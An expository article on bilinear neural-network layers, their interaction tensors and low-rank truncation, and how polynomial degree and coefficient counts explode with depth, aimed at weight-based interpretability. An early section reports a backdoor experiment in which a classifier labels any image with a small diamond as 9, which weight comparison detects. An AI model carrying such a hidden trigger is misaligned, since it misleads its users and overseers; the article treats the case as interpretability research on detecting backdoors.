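# Exponential coefficient growth and truncated contraction in stacked bilinear layers

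## Bilinear layers, tensors and low-rank approximation

A bilinear layer is a part of a neural network that applies two matrices to its input, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and applies a third matrix to the products. Each output is a polynomial of degree two in the inputs. A stack of these layers also computes a polynomial, whose degree doubles with every layer. A table of this polynomial's coefficients describes how the network behaves on every possible input, but the size of the table grows exponentially with the degree. Physicists and numerical analysts handle such arrays as tensor networks, storing one huge array as many small ones and discarding the parts that contribute least.

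Most of the interest in these coefficients comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithm a trained network has learned.

### Why read the weights

Researchers usually study a network by running it on a sample of data and looking at its activations, the intermediate numbers it produces. What they find may not hold outside that sample. The weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training, determine the network's output for every input. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) show why this matters in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, using a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. They trained an image classifier to label any picture containing a small black diamond as the digit 9. Comparing outputs on pictures without the diamond missed the change, but comparing the weights detected it.

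The activation function makes the weights of a standard network hard to interpret. A standard layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W and then applies a fixed function to each entry of the result. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero. Sharkey (2023) made the first case for bilinear layers on these grounds in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*. A ReLU layer can be written as Wx multiplied entry by entry by a vector of zeros and ones, which switches some entries off. But finding out which entries are off requires running the input through the layer, which the analysis is meant to avoid. A layer with 100 ReLUs can act as any of up to 2^100 different matrices, depending on the input.

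*Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) identifies two more problems with activation functions. They typically create interactions of every order among the inputs, so no finite table of coefficients can describe them. They also act on individual entries, which prevents the analyst from changing to more convenient coordinates. A bilinear layer replaces the switch's zeros and ones with a second matrix product, which is linear in the input, so linear algebra applies again.

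### The layer as a table of interactions

Throughout, a bilinear layer is a layer that computes

```
y = D((Lx) * (Rx))
```

where L, R and D are matrices and * multiplies entry by entry. The width h is the length of the vector passed between layers. The hidden size r is the number of products formed inside the layer, so L and R have r rows each and D has r columns.

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two products and one output. Let the rows of L be (1, 2) and (0, 1), let the rows of R be (3, 1) and (−3, 1), and let D add the two products. Then

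```
y = (x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ + x₂) + x₂(−3x₁ + x₂)
  = 3x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + 3x₂²
```

This is a quadratic form, meaning that every term multiplies two inputs. Its coefficients can be written as a square matrix, where the entry in row i and column j is the weight on xᵢxⱼ. Each product contributes the outer product of its row of L with its row of R, which is the matrix of all pairwise products of their entries. The first contributes a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), the second contributes one with rows (0, 0) and (−3, 1), and the sum has rows (3, 1) and (3, 3). *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) calls this coefficient matrix an interaction matrix.

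The matrix in this example also contains redundant information. Its two off-diagonal entries, 1 and 3, both multiply x₁x₂, so only their sum, 4, affects the output. Exchanging L and R would swap the two entries without changing the output. We can therefore replace the matrix with the average of itself and its transpose. This average, called the symmetric part, has rows (3, 2) and (2, 3). The remainder, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping its indices changes its sign. The product xᵢxⱼ stays the same under that swap, so the remainder's contributions cancel for every x. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that two bilinear layers with different L and R compute the same function whenever their symmetric parts agree. Averaging within each layer this way is called layer-wise symmetrisation.

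A purely quadratic layer gives the same output for x and −x, so it cannot represent a linear dependence on one input. It also cannot represent a constant. Appending an entry that always equals 1 to the input solves both problems. A product such as (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 2) is then a quadratic form in the three inputs 1, x₁ and x₂, and it expands to x₁x₂ + 2x₁ + x₂ + 2. Products of 1 with a real input supply the linear terms, and 1 times 1 supplies the constant. The layer's biases become an extra column in its matrices. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models and saw no harm in performance, except in a classifier that had to learn a threshold, where a bias helped a great deal.

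### What the layer costs in performance

The bilinear layer predates its use in interpretability. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) tested it in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and traced it through Dauphin and colleagues to 2007 work by Mnih and Hinton. It is a variant of the gated linear unit, which multiplies two linear maps of the input after passing one through an activation function; the bilinear layer omits that function. Shazeer matched all variants for parameters and computation and measured log-perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better. The bilinear layer reached 1.648, compared with 1.677 for ReLU, 1.679 for the smoother GELU, and 1.636 for SwiGLU, the gated unit that many language models now use. Shazeer offered no explanation for these results.

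Pearce and colleagues found the same ordering in small models with about 30 million parameters. SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes over the data to reach the bilinear model's final loss, but each pass took longer, and with equal training time the losses were nearly equal (1.336 against 1.337).

The most recent figures, from 2026, compare how many batches of training data four language models of about 500 million parameters needed to reach the same loss. Replacing SwiGLU with the bilinear layer made practically no difference. Also replacing softmax attention, the mechanism by which transformers move information between words, with a polynomial substitute increased the number of batches by about 4%. The substitute had about 10% more parameters, and it lacked the optimised GPU code available for softmax attention, so the comparison counted training steps rather than hours. In smaller models the polynomial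 versions did much worse, perhaps because the training recipe suited softmax attention at that size. The experimenter's estimate for the attention substitute ranged from 15% worse to 10% better. The results are encouraging for the bilinear layer itself, though 500 million parameters is still far below the size of a leading model.

Almost no deployed model uses bilinear layers. In the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) note that gated units with an activation function remain the default and conclude that a bilinear model has to be trained from scratch. That may be too strict. Pearce and colleagues took TinyLlama, an already trained model with 1.1 billion parameters, and gradually flattened its activation function into a linear one over 120 million tokens of further training. After another 280 million tokens, the loss was about 0.05 above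 that of a control model that kept its activation function, and the gap was still closing. However, an analyst who uses this method reads the weights of the converted model, and the original may have worked differently.

### Tensors and contraction

With several outputs there is one interaction matrix for each. Stacked, they form an array with three indices, one for the output and two for the inputs:

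```
B[k,i,j] = sum over a of  D[k,a] L[a,i] R[a,j]
y[k]     = sum over i, j of  B[k,i,j] x[i] x[j]
```

A tensor is an array with any number of indices, and that number is its order. A vector has order one, a matrix order two, and B order three. B is the layer's interaction tensor, the array of weights that gives the output when multiplied by copies of the input. A layer with a nonlinear activation function has no such tensor. One can still combine its three weight matrices into a three-index array, as Tarasov and colleagues remark, but multiplying that array by copies of the input does not give the output.

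Both formulas use contraction, which means multiplying two tensors and summing over an index they share, as in matrix multiplication. The shared index disappears and all others remain, so contracting B with one copy of x leaves a matrix, and contracting that matrix with the other copy leaves the output vector. One can also contract B on the output side with a direction u in output space. If u is the direction along which a classifier scores the digit 5, the result is a single interaction matrix for that score.

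Written out in full, B is large even for one layer. A language model that Pearce and colleagues trained has width 512 and hidden size 2,048. Its L, R and D together hold about 3.1 million numbers, while B would hold 134 million. For a width of 4,096, as in the language model LLaMA-3-8B, Tarasov and colleagues' count comes to roughly 69 billion entries per layer.

So one keeps the small matrices and need not assemble B from them. This is a tensor network, a large tensor stored as small tensors joined by shared indices. A shared index is called a bond, and its bond dimension is the number of values it takes. In a single layer, L, R and D are joined by a small tensor whose entries are one where its three indices are equal and zero elsewhere, and each of the three bonds has dimension r. The bond between consecutive layers has dimension h. People usually draw these networks as diagrams, with a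 shape for each tensor and a line for each index. The order of the contractions never changes the result, but it can enormously change the amount of computation.

In the tutorial *A gentle introduction to tensor networks* (2025), Thomas Dooms observes that a SwiGLU without its activation function is exactly a canonical polyadic decomposition, which writes a tensor as a sum of terms, each the outer product of one vector per index. The sum has r terms, one for each product inside the layer.

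The Frobenius norm measures the size of a tensor. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is the ordinary length of the tensor when its entries are listed as a vector. The raw interaction matrix of the example, with rows (3, 1) and (3, 3), has a squared norm of 28, while its symmetric part has a squared norm of 26. The difference of 2 comes from the antisymmetric part, which has no effect on any output. Errors measured on unsymmetrised weights can therefore include differences that do not affect the function.

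### The best low-rank matrix

Compression uses the singular value decomposition, which expresses any matrix M as a sum of terms σuvᵀ, where σ is a positive number and u and v are unit vectors. The u's of different terms are orthogonal, and so are the v's. The numbers σ are the singular values, listed in descending order by convention, and the rank of M is the number of them. Because of the orthogonality, the squared Frobenius norm of M is the sum of the squared singular values.

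Truncation keeps only the first k terms. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no other matrix of rank k or less is closer to M in the Frobenius norm. The columns of a rank-k matrix all lie in some k-dimensional subspace, and the closest such matrix to M is the projection of M onto that subspace. The squared norm of the projection is a weighted sum of the squared singular values, where the weight on each is the share of the squared length of its vector u that lies in the subspace. Each weight is at most 1, and the weights sum to at most k. The total is therefore largest when the k largest singular values get full weight, as they do under truncation. The squared error is the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values.

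The matrix with rows (3, 2) and (2, 3) has singular value 5 in the direction (1, 1) and singular value 1 in the direction (1, −1), with both directions scaled to length one. Keeping only the first gives a matrix whose four entries are all 2.5. Every entry is off by 0.5, so the error has norm 1, and the discarded weight is 1/26 of the sum of squared singular values, or just under 4%. The layer now computes 2.5(x₁ + x₂)² instead of 3x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + 3x₂². Both give 10 at the input (1, 1), but at (1, −1) the true output is 2 and the approximation gives 0, so an approximation with a small error in norm can still lose the entire output on a particular input.

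No decomposition works as well for tensors with three or more indices as the singular value decomposition does for matrices. Finding the smallest number of terms in a canonical polyadic decomposition is NP-hard, and for a fixed number of terms a best approximation sometimes doesn't exist, as Tarasov and colleagues note. The practical workaround is to split the indices into two groups, treat the tensor as a matrix with one group indexing the rows and the other the columns, and apply the singular value decomposition to that matrix.

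### What single layers have shown

Pearce and colleagues applied these methods to trained layers. They chose an output direction, contracted the interaction tensor with it, and decomposed the resulting symmetric matrix into its eigenvectors. For a symmetric matrix, this is equivalent to the singular value decomposition, except that each term keeps its sign. The output along that direction is then a sum of terms λ(v·x)², where v is an eigenvector and λ its eigenvalue, with no cross terms between eigenvectors.

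In a classifier for handwritten digits, only a small fraction of each digit's 512 eigenvalues had any noticeable size. The leading eigenvectors showed recognisable strokes when drawn as images. For the digit 5, two of them respond to the top bar at different positions and two more to the lower part. Networks trained from different random starts had similar leading eigenvectors, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. In an earlier workshop version of the work, ten eigenvectors per digit were enough to keep accuracy within 1% of the full model.

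The most convincing test has a known answer. The team trained a classifier to say whether a picture resembles one particular image of a 1, or its photographic negative. The result was a single large eigenvalue whose eigenvector was the target image. Earlier researchers had solved the same problem in a conventional network, but they needed the training data and a hint.

Results were weaker for language models. The team took their output directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. In a small model trained on children's stories, they found a circuit that flips the sentiment of the predicted next word when the current word is a negation such as "not". When an input feature for the negation is active together with one that favours negative words, the circuit activates an output feature that favours positive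 words. Two eigenvectors reproduced the activity of that output feature with a correlation of 0.66. The team picked this circuit by hand, but across features in three models, most approximations from two eigenvectors correlated above 0.75 with the true activity, counting only inputs on which the feature was active. The correlation depends heavily on how long the autoencoder is trained. In one comparison, the average rose from 0.17 to 0.59 with sixteen times the training, while the autoencoder's reconstruction error barely changed.

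That reliance on autoencoders makes the analysis depend on data again, because autoencoders are trained on a sample of activations. In a shallow network, the final layer's weights provide the output directions directly, but a layer in the middle of a deep network has no such directions available. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg tried a method that uses only weights. It treats each eigenvector of the last layer as an output direction for the layer before it, and repeats this down to the input. They applied it to a two-layer digit classifier. However, every layer multiplies the number of eigenvectors, and they doubted that the method would be useful on its own for very large models.

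## How degree and coefficient count grow with depth

Each output of a single bilinear layer has one matrix of coefficients, which is small enough to store and decompose. With two layers, each output's coefficient table has four input indices instead of two, and with three layers it has eight. An analyst can therefore write out the polynomial only for very shallow networks.

### Composing two layers

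Suppose a first layer takes two inputs and computes

```
y₁ = x₁x₂
y₂ = (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂²
```

and a second layer computes (y₁ + y₂)(y₁ − y₂), which is y₁² − y₂². Substituting the first layer into the second gives

```
z = x₁²x₂² − (x₁² − x₂²)²
  = −x₁⁴ + 3x₁²x₂² − x₂⁴
```

Every term now multiplies four inputs. The same substitution works for any two layers with interaction tensors B₁ and B₂:

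```
z[m] = sum over k, l of        B₂[m,k,l] y[k] y[l]
     = sum over i, j, p, q of  T[m,i,j,p,q] x[i] x[j] x[p] x[q]

T[m,i,j,p,q] = sum over k, l of  B₂[m,k,l] B₁[k,i,j] B₁[l,p,q]
```

T is the interaction tensor of the two layers together. B₁ appears in it twice because the second layer multiplies two quantities that both come from the first.

If the values entering a layer are polynomials in the original input of degree at most n, then so are their linear combinations, and the product of two such combinations has degree at most 2n. The original input has degree 1, so after L layers the output has degree at most 2^L. The degree can be lower if the highest-degree terms cancel.

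Without a constant entry, every term has exactly the maximum degree. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, consider this harmful to generalisation because real problems often depend on low-degree terms. A constant entry allows terms of every degree up to the maximum. A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, also allows lower-degree terms.

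### Two ways to count

In a network with d inputs plus a constant, the interaction tensor for an output of degree n has n input indices. Each index takes d + 1 values, so the tensor has (d+1)^n entries.

As in a single layer, tensor entries that multiply the same product of inputs affect the output only through their sum. For example, the product x₁x₂x₃x₄ occurs at 24 places in a tensor with four input indices, once for each ordering. The polynomial therefore needs only one coefficient per distinct product, or monomial. As Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain, each polynomial corresponds to exactly one tensor that is symmetric under all reorderings of its input indices, so keeping one coefficient per monomial loses no information.

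To count the monomials, note that each one is a choice of n factors from d + 1 entries, where repeats are allowed and order does not matter. The constant fills any unused places. Such a choice can be drawn as a row of n stars and d bars, where the number of stars before the first bar is the power of the first entry, the number between the first and second bars is the power of the second, and so on. The row has d + n places, and choosing which n of them hold stars fixes the monomial. The count is therefore

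```
C(d+n, n) = (d+n)! / (d! n!)
```

With two inputs and two layers, the tensor has 3⁴ = 81 entries per output and the polynomial has C(6, 4) = 15 monomials. When d is much larger than n, the ratio of entries to monomials approaches n!, the number of ways to order n different factors. At d = 256, the ratio is about 2 for one layer, 23 for two and 36,000 for three.

Even with that saving, the number of monomials grows very fast. The table gives the number for one output and the memory needed to store their coefficients at 4 bytes each. A petabyte (PB) is a million gigabytes.

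| Layers | Degree | Monomials, d = 256 | Memory | Monomials, d = 768 | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33,153 | 0.13 MB | 296,065 | 1.2 MB |
| 2 | 4 | 186,043,585 | 0.74 GB | 14,685,120,065 | 59 GB |
| 3 | 8 | 5.3 × 10¹⁴ | 2.1 PB | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ | 13,000 PB |
| 4 | 16 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹¹ PB | 8.3 × 10³² | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ PB |

### Where writing out the polynomial stops

The total memory needed also depends on how many outputs the analyst wants. Dooms and colleagues trained a classifier on SVHN, a dataset of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. A linear map turns each greyscale image into 256 numbers, three bilinear layers follow, and a final linear map produces ten scores. For a two-layer version of this model, the polynomials for all ten digits would take 7.4 GB, which fits on one graphics card. For the three-layer model, they would take 21 PB. The team measured 84.2%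 accuracy with two layers, 85.4% with three and 86.5% with four, so stopping at two would lose little accuracy on this task.

Even the two-layer case can take a lot of memory, depending on the choice of inputs and outputs. The figures above treat the 256 embedded numbers as the inputs. A polynomial in the 1,024 original pixels would take 185 GB per output, because the linear embedding reduces d from 1,024 to 256 without raising the degree. Even with the embedded inputs, an analyst who wants all 256 outputs of the second layer, perhaps to see what a third layer could do with them, needs 190 GB.

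Language models reach the limit sooner. Pearce and colleagues based one of their bilinear models on the architecture of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with a width of 768. At this width, the polynomials for all 768 outputs take about 0.9 GB for one layer and would take 45,000 GB for two. A large server could hold the 59 GB needed for one chosen output direction after two layers, but this would not describe the whole layer.

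The polynomial can therefore be written out for two layers of a small image model with few outputs, but for only one layer of a language model at full width. Better hardware will barely raise this limit, since at d = 256 the third layer multiplies the memory by about 2.8 million. According to the discussion under Riggs's post *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant* (2026), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research ran into the same exponential growth in 2022, when it tried to interpret ordinary, non-bilinear networks by splitting them into terms of different orders.

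### Few weights, many coefficients

The number of stored weights grows only linearly with depth. Each layer adds its own L, R and D, so with h = r = 256 it adds 3 × 256² = 196,608 weights. Three layers hold about 590,000 weights, or 2.4 MB. A single output of those three layers has about 900 million times as many coefficients as the layers have weights.

The gap between degree and parameter count widens with depth. In *Deep Tree Tensor Networks*, Nie (2025) built image models with 34 to 56 blocks. Each block multiplies two linear functions of its input and adds the result to that input. The largest model has 35.9 million parameters, and without its optional normalisation its degree can reach 2⁵⁶, about 7 × 10¹⁶.

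With so few weights behind them, the coefficients cannot vary independently. This does not mean that most of them are zero. They have to satisfy equations that tie them to one another, and a small case from Kileel, Trager and Bruna (2019), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, shows how such an equation arises. Their networks raise linear functions to a fixed power instead of multiplying two different ones. Take two inputs, two squares and three outputs:

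```
output k = a[k] (w·x)² + b[k] (v·x)²      for k = 1, 2, 3
```

Each of the three outputs is a quadratic in two variables with three coefficients, so there are nine coefficients in all. The network can't set all nine freely, even though it has ten weights. All three outputs are combinations of the same two squares, so the three rows of coefficients are always linearly dependent and the determinant of the 3 × 3 table is always zero. The tables that the network can produce form an eight-dimensional set. Two of the ten weights are redundant, because doubling w and dividing every a[k] by 4 leaves the function unchanged, and the same holds for v and b[k].

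By the same reasoning, the dimension of the set of reachable polynomials is in general at most the number of weights minus the number of independent ways to change the weights without changing the function. For networks with power activations, Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues subtract one for each hidden unit in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (2025).

A bilinear layer has more freedom of this kind, because an analyst can rescale each row of L and each row of R and compensate in D, and can also change coordinates on the bond between two layers. With h = r = 256 and three layers, the rescalings account for 1,536 dimensions and the two bonds for 131,072. Removing these dimensions leaves at most about 457,000 independent directions for all 256 outputs together.

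Networks of powers often attain their bound. *Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks* (2024) proves that networks with equal widths in every layer attain it whenever the power is at least two, unless the space of coefficients is smaller than the bound. Since ab = ((a+b)² − (a−b)²)/4, r products can be rewritten as 2r squares, but the exact dimension for bilinear layers must still be calculated separately.

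The constraints can disappear when there are very few inputs. In *Minimal Filling Architectures for Polynomial Neural Networks*, Dao and Rodriguez (2026) looked for the narrowest networks whose coefficients can vary in every direction. One of their examples has two inputs, one output and six layers of squares, with widths 3, 4, 5, 4, 6 and 4. Its output has degree 64 but only 65 coefficients, because with two inputs and no constant the number of monomials is the degree plus one. The network reaches all 65 dimensions. Narrowing only the fourth hidden layer, from 4 to 3, reduces the reachable set to 39 dimensions.

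The coefficient count therefore explodes only when high degree is combined with many inputs. With 256 inputs and a constant, a two-layer network would need at least 186 million weights to set the coefficients of even one output freely.

### The network as a tree

The formula for T also shows how the stored weights determine the full tensor. Draw each interaction tensor as a node with one line going up for its output and two going down for its inputs. Two layers then look like this:

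```
             z
             |
             B₂
           /    \
         B₁      B₁
        /  \    /  \
       x    x  x    x
```

A third layer adds one node at the top, with two copies of the two-layer tree below it. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 nodes above eight copies of the input. In general, each added layer doubles the number of input copies, and the tree has one node fewer than it has input copies.

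This is a tree tensor network, a tensor network whose bonds form no loops. Unusually, all nodes at the same level are copies of one tensor, as Nie and Dooms et al. both describe. Each layer therefore needs only one stored copy, in the form of the three matrices L, R and D. Each layer doubles the degree but adds a fixed amount of storage, so storage grows only with the logarithm of the degree.

The identical copies are also why running the network takes little compute. Contracting the tree from the bottom up, with the same x at every leaf, gives the same result at every node of a level, so the network computes that result once and uses it twice. A forward pass through three layers therefore evaluates three nodes instead of seven.

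Running the network contracts the tree from the inputs to the outputs, but an analyst can also start from an output direction and work down, or join the tree to a second copy of itself. With these contractions, one can compute some properties of the full tensor exactly, including its norm, without writing the tensor out. The layered network is therefore already a compact form of its interaction tensor, and any further compression can start from the small tensors in the tree.

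### Attention raises the degree faster

In a transformer, bilinear layers alternate with attention layers. Let x[s] be the vector at position s in the text. Standard attention scores each pair of positions by the inner product of a query, which is a linear function of x[s], and a key, which is a linear function of x[t]. It then passes the scores through softmax, which is not a polynomial. The bilinear substitute that Riggs tested uses the product of two such scores instead:

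```
out[s] = sum over t of  (Q₁x[s] · K₁x[t]) (Q₂x[s] · K₂x[t]) V x[t]
```

Q₁, Q₂, K₁, K₂ and V are weight matrices, and V includes the layer's output projection. Each of the two scores contains one factor of x[s] and one of x[t], and the vector that the layer passes on contributes another x[t]. Every term therefore multiplies five input entries, two from position s and three from position t, so the layer has degree 5. Adding a causal mask or rotary position embeddings doesn't change the degree, because the mask only sets the scores for later positions to zero and the embeddings only rotate queries and keys by fixed angles.

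One such layer is already too large to write out at moderate width. With 256 entries per position and no constants, there are C(257, 2) ways to choose the two factors from position s and C(258, 3) ways to choose the three from position t. Multiplying these gives about 9.3 × 10¹⁰ monomials for one output and one pair of positions, and storing their coefficients takes 372 GB at 4 bytes each. This is about 500 times the count for two bilinear layers of the same width.

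Composing layers multiplies their degrees. A block with an attention layer of degree 5 and a bilinear layer of degree 2 has degree 10, in either order. Two such blocks have degree 100, and the twelve blocks of a model shaped like GPT-2 small have degree 10¹². Without attention, twelve bilinear layers have degree 2¹² = 4,096.

Even the smallest language models in this line of work are far too large to write out as explicit polynomials. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained one with two bilinear attention layers, no bilinear layers between them and a width of 256. Ignoring a normalisation step before the output, the model is a polynomial of degree 25, while its attention layers hold about 790,000 weights. The team compared 101 snapshots of this model from different points in training, using the small stored tensors for every comparison.

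## Preparing a trained network for analysis

The counts so far assumed a plain stack of bilinear layers. Trained networks also have biases, residual connections, an embedding at the bottom and an output matrix at the top, and most normalise their activations between layers. An analyst can enlarge or multiply the stored matrices to absorb all of these exactly, except the normalisation. It is best to do this after training because the enlarged matrices run slowly on GPUs, according to *Introduction*, an online tutorial on stacked bilinear networks. The tutorial's software trains ordinary linear layers and converts them afterwards.

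### Biases and residual connections

A bilinear layer with biases a, b and e computes

```
y = D((Lx + a) * (Rx + b)) + e
```

As in a single layer, a constant 1 appended to the input absorbs a and b, but in a stack every layer also has to pass that constant on to the next. One extra product is enough. It multiplies the constant by itself, and the result becomes the first entry of the output. The same product also supplies e:

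```
L' = | 1  0 |     R' = | 1  0 |     D' = | 1  0 |
     | a  L |          | b  R |          | e  D |
```

The first column of L' and of R' multiplies the constant. The width and the hidden size each grow by one, and the function stays the same.

The constant also lets the layer include its residual connection. Since xᵢ = 1 · xᵢ, the layer can pass its input through using h more products, each multiplying the constant by one input entry, and D' adds these products to the matching outputs. This enlarges the hidden layer more than the biases do. In Pearce and colleagues' language model with width 512, the hidden size would rise from 2,048 to 2,561. The interaction tensor barely grows, because its size depends only on the width.

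*Introduction* instead keeps the residual path as a separate network and writes the whole model as a sum of networks with matching outputs. This is easier to read with only one or two layers. However, the second layer multiplies combinations of x and the first layer's output, so expanding the sum gives 5 terms after two layers, 20 after three and 230 after four. The enlarged matrices avoid this expansion and leave a single bond between consecutive layers. That bond carries both the residual path and the layer's own contribution, so a later truncation acts on both.

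### Embedding and output matrices

If the first layer receives x = Et, where t is the raw input and E the embedding matrix, then Lx = (LE)t. Replacing the layer's matrices L and R with LE and RE removes the embedding as a separate step. For the house-number classifier of Dooms and colleagues, this would increase each matrix from 256 columns to 1,024, one for each pixel.

The analyst can avoid most of this growth by folding only part of E into the first layer. Any such E factors into a 256 × 256 matrix T and a matrix Q whose 256 rows are orthogonal unit vectors. Folding in only T keeps the input at 256 numbers and gives the coefficient table the same Frobenius norm as the full table over pixels. Dooms and colleagues' compression algorithm begins with this factorisation.

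In a language model, t has a 1 for the token (the word or word fragment) at that position and 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Folding in the whole embedding therefore creates coefficients for pairs of different tokens at the same position, which can never occur, so it is usually better to keep the embedding separate.

The output matrix U multiplies the last layer's D. With ten classes and a width of 256, the product UD has 10 rows instead of D's 256, which makes the network smaller. The analysis stops at the logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities, because softmax is not a polynomial.

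### Choosing output directions

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so with two classes only the difference between the logits matters. Pearce and colleagues decomposed this difference in their test with a known answer. With more classes, the analyst can subtract the average row of U from each row. This removes a component that does not affect predictions but would otherwise count towards the network's norm.

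A single row of U gives the polynomial for one class. The difference between two rows gives the polynomial that decides between those classes, which is more useful for explaining why the network confuses one with the other.

For a layer in the middle of a network, Pearce and colleagues suggest treating the interaction tensor as a matrix with one row per output. Its left singular vectors are output directions, ordered by how much of the layer's norm they account for. Computing them requires no data. However, the ordering ignores later layers, which may make little use of a direction with a large singular value.

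### Why stacked products need normalisation

Doubling the input of a purely quadratic layer quadruples its output. *Normalisation*, a chapter of the same tutorial, bounds the norm of (Lx) * (Rx) by a constant k times the squared norm of x. If every layer has the same k, then k times the norm is at most squared at each layer. If this product starts at 2, the bound reaches 2¹²⁸ after seven layers, just above the largest number that standard 32-bit floating point can hold. If it starts at 1/2, the activations round to zero after eight layers.

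Most current language models control the scale with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. The gains are easy to fold into the next L and R, since they only rescale the columns. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) describes this step for a small conventional transformer. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which can be folded in the same way because it is a linear map. The division by c, the root mean square of the current input, cannot be folded into the weights because no polynomial equals 1/c.

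In a purely quadratic stack, the division turns out to be almost harmless. For a quadratic layer B,

```
B(x/c) = B(x) / c²
```

so normalising the input only rescales the output. The next normalisation divides by the root mean square of this rescaled vector, and the factor c² cancels. The same happens at every layer except the last. The whole network therefore computes the polynomial of the unnormalised stack, divided by one positive number.

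The two-layer example from the previous section, with y₁ = x₁x₂, y₂ = x₁² − x₂² and z = y₁² − y₂², shows the cancellation. At the input (2, 1), the unnormalised stack gives y = (2, 3) and z = −5. With a normalisation before each layer, the first division changes y to (0.8, 1.2), and the final output is −0.77. This equals −5/6.5, where 6.5 is the mean square of the original y, so the first division has no effect on the final output.

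Analysing the unnormalised polynomial then gives the exact predicted class and the exact ratios between logit differences, but not the exact confidence, because the softmax depends on the scale of the logits. The cancellation also fails when activations are close to zero, because PyTorch adds a small constant to the normalisation denominator to avoid division by zero.

Biases and residual connections break the argument. Take a layer with one input that computes (x + 1)(x + 2) = x² + 3x + 2. Dividing x by c gives

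```
x²/c² + 3x/c + 2
```

The three terms now scale differently, so their balance depends on the size of the input. A residual layer computes x + B(x)/c², where only the second term shrinks. In both cases the normalised network no longer matches the unnormalised polynomial, even up to scale.

### Replacing the division during training

A shallow network may need no normalisation at all. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues left both biases and normalisation out of their one-layer digit classifier.

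For deeper image classifiers, Dooms and colleagues divided activations by an average norm over the training batch instead of each input's own norm. This average is fixed after training, so they multiplied it into a neighbouring matrix. When the division comes just before a layer, the analyst divides the columns of L and R that act on real inputs by the average, but not the constant's column. The resulting network is an ordinary polynomial, and its analysis is exact for every logit on every input, with biases included.

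The weakness of this method is in training. As *Normalisation* points out, a batch average divides all inputs by the same number, so it leaves their relative sizes unchanged. If one input is 10% larger than another in the same direction, its output from a purely quadratic stack is 2.1 times as large as the other's after three layers and about 450 times as large after six. Dooms and colleagues successfully trained networks of up to four layers this way, but that is little evidence that the method would work for twelve.

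Bilinear attention adds another difficulty because each term mixes entries from two positions. If each position has its own norm, the terms for different positions are divided by different numbers, so no common factor can be taken out of the sum.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoided this in their two-layer language model. They normalised only once, just before the output matrix, by dividing the whole sequence by the root mean square of the first token's hidden state. The biases in the model's queries and keys cause no problem because the division comes after them. Analysing the polynomial gives the exact ranking of next tokens at every position, and the unknown scale is the same throughout the sequence. The scale is also easy to tabulate. The causal mask prevents the first position from depending on later ones, so the published formula gives at most one value for each of the 4,096 tokens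 in the vocabulary. However, nothing controls the activations inside the network, and two layers are a mild test of whether training stays stable without that control.

### Keeping RMSNorm

Some researchers who train bilinear transformers regard RMSNorm as itself a tensor network. This is nearly true for residual bilinear layers without attention, if the layers have no biases inside their products. A quadratic layer uses its normalised input twice, so it divides by the square of RMSNorm's divisor c. Although c contains a square root, c² is a polynomial in x.

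To see how this works across layers, write the current vector as a fraction N/q, where N is a vector and q a positive number. At the start, N = x and q = 1. Let s be the mean square of the entries of N. Normalising N/q cancels q, so the bilinear part contributes B(N)/s, and the layer's output is

```
N/q + B(N)/s = (sN + qB(N)) / (qs)
```

The new numerator is sN + qB(N) and the new denominator is qs. Since s is quadratic in N, every term multiplies exactly three entries of the old pair (q, N). The layer is therefore a cubic polynomial map on that pair, and a stack of such maps is a tensor network. A single division at the end recovers the original output, including its scale. Replacing s with s + εq² accounts for ε, the small constant in PyTorch's denominator.

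The degree now triples with every layer, so twelve layers give degree 3¹² = 531,441, compared with 4,096 without normalisation. The final division also complicates compression, because a small error in N can cause a large error in N/q when q is small. A bound on the error in the cubic network therefore does not directly bound the error in the output.

The biases a and b have to be absent, so a network intended for this analysis should be trained without them. They create terms linear in the normalised input, which carry a single factor of 1/c and so bring back the square root. The output bias e does not cause this problem. Attention does, because its three factors from the attended position introduce an odd power of that position's norm.

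For a network that already has such biases, the analyst can still fix each c at the value it takes on one chosen input. *TensorLens* (2026) does this for conventional transformers, treating each input's normalisation statistics and attention weights as fixed numbers so that these parts of the model become linear maps. In a bilinear network, fixing only the norms leaves a polynomial that matches the original network exactly at the chosen input. Any input with different norms needs a new polynomial, so the analysis loses the main advantage of reading weights.

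### Checking the conversion

Small mistakes in these steps are easy to make. The formula that Pearce and colleagues print for absorbing biases puts the second bias vector into both matrices, which gives the wrong function unless the two biases are equal. The sample code in *Introduction* for symmetrising a layer multiplies by 0.5 instead of 0.25, so it doubles the layer's output. Repeating that error in all three layers of a purely quadratic stack would multiply the final output by 2⁷ = 128.

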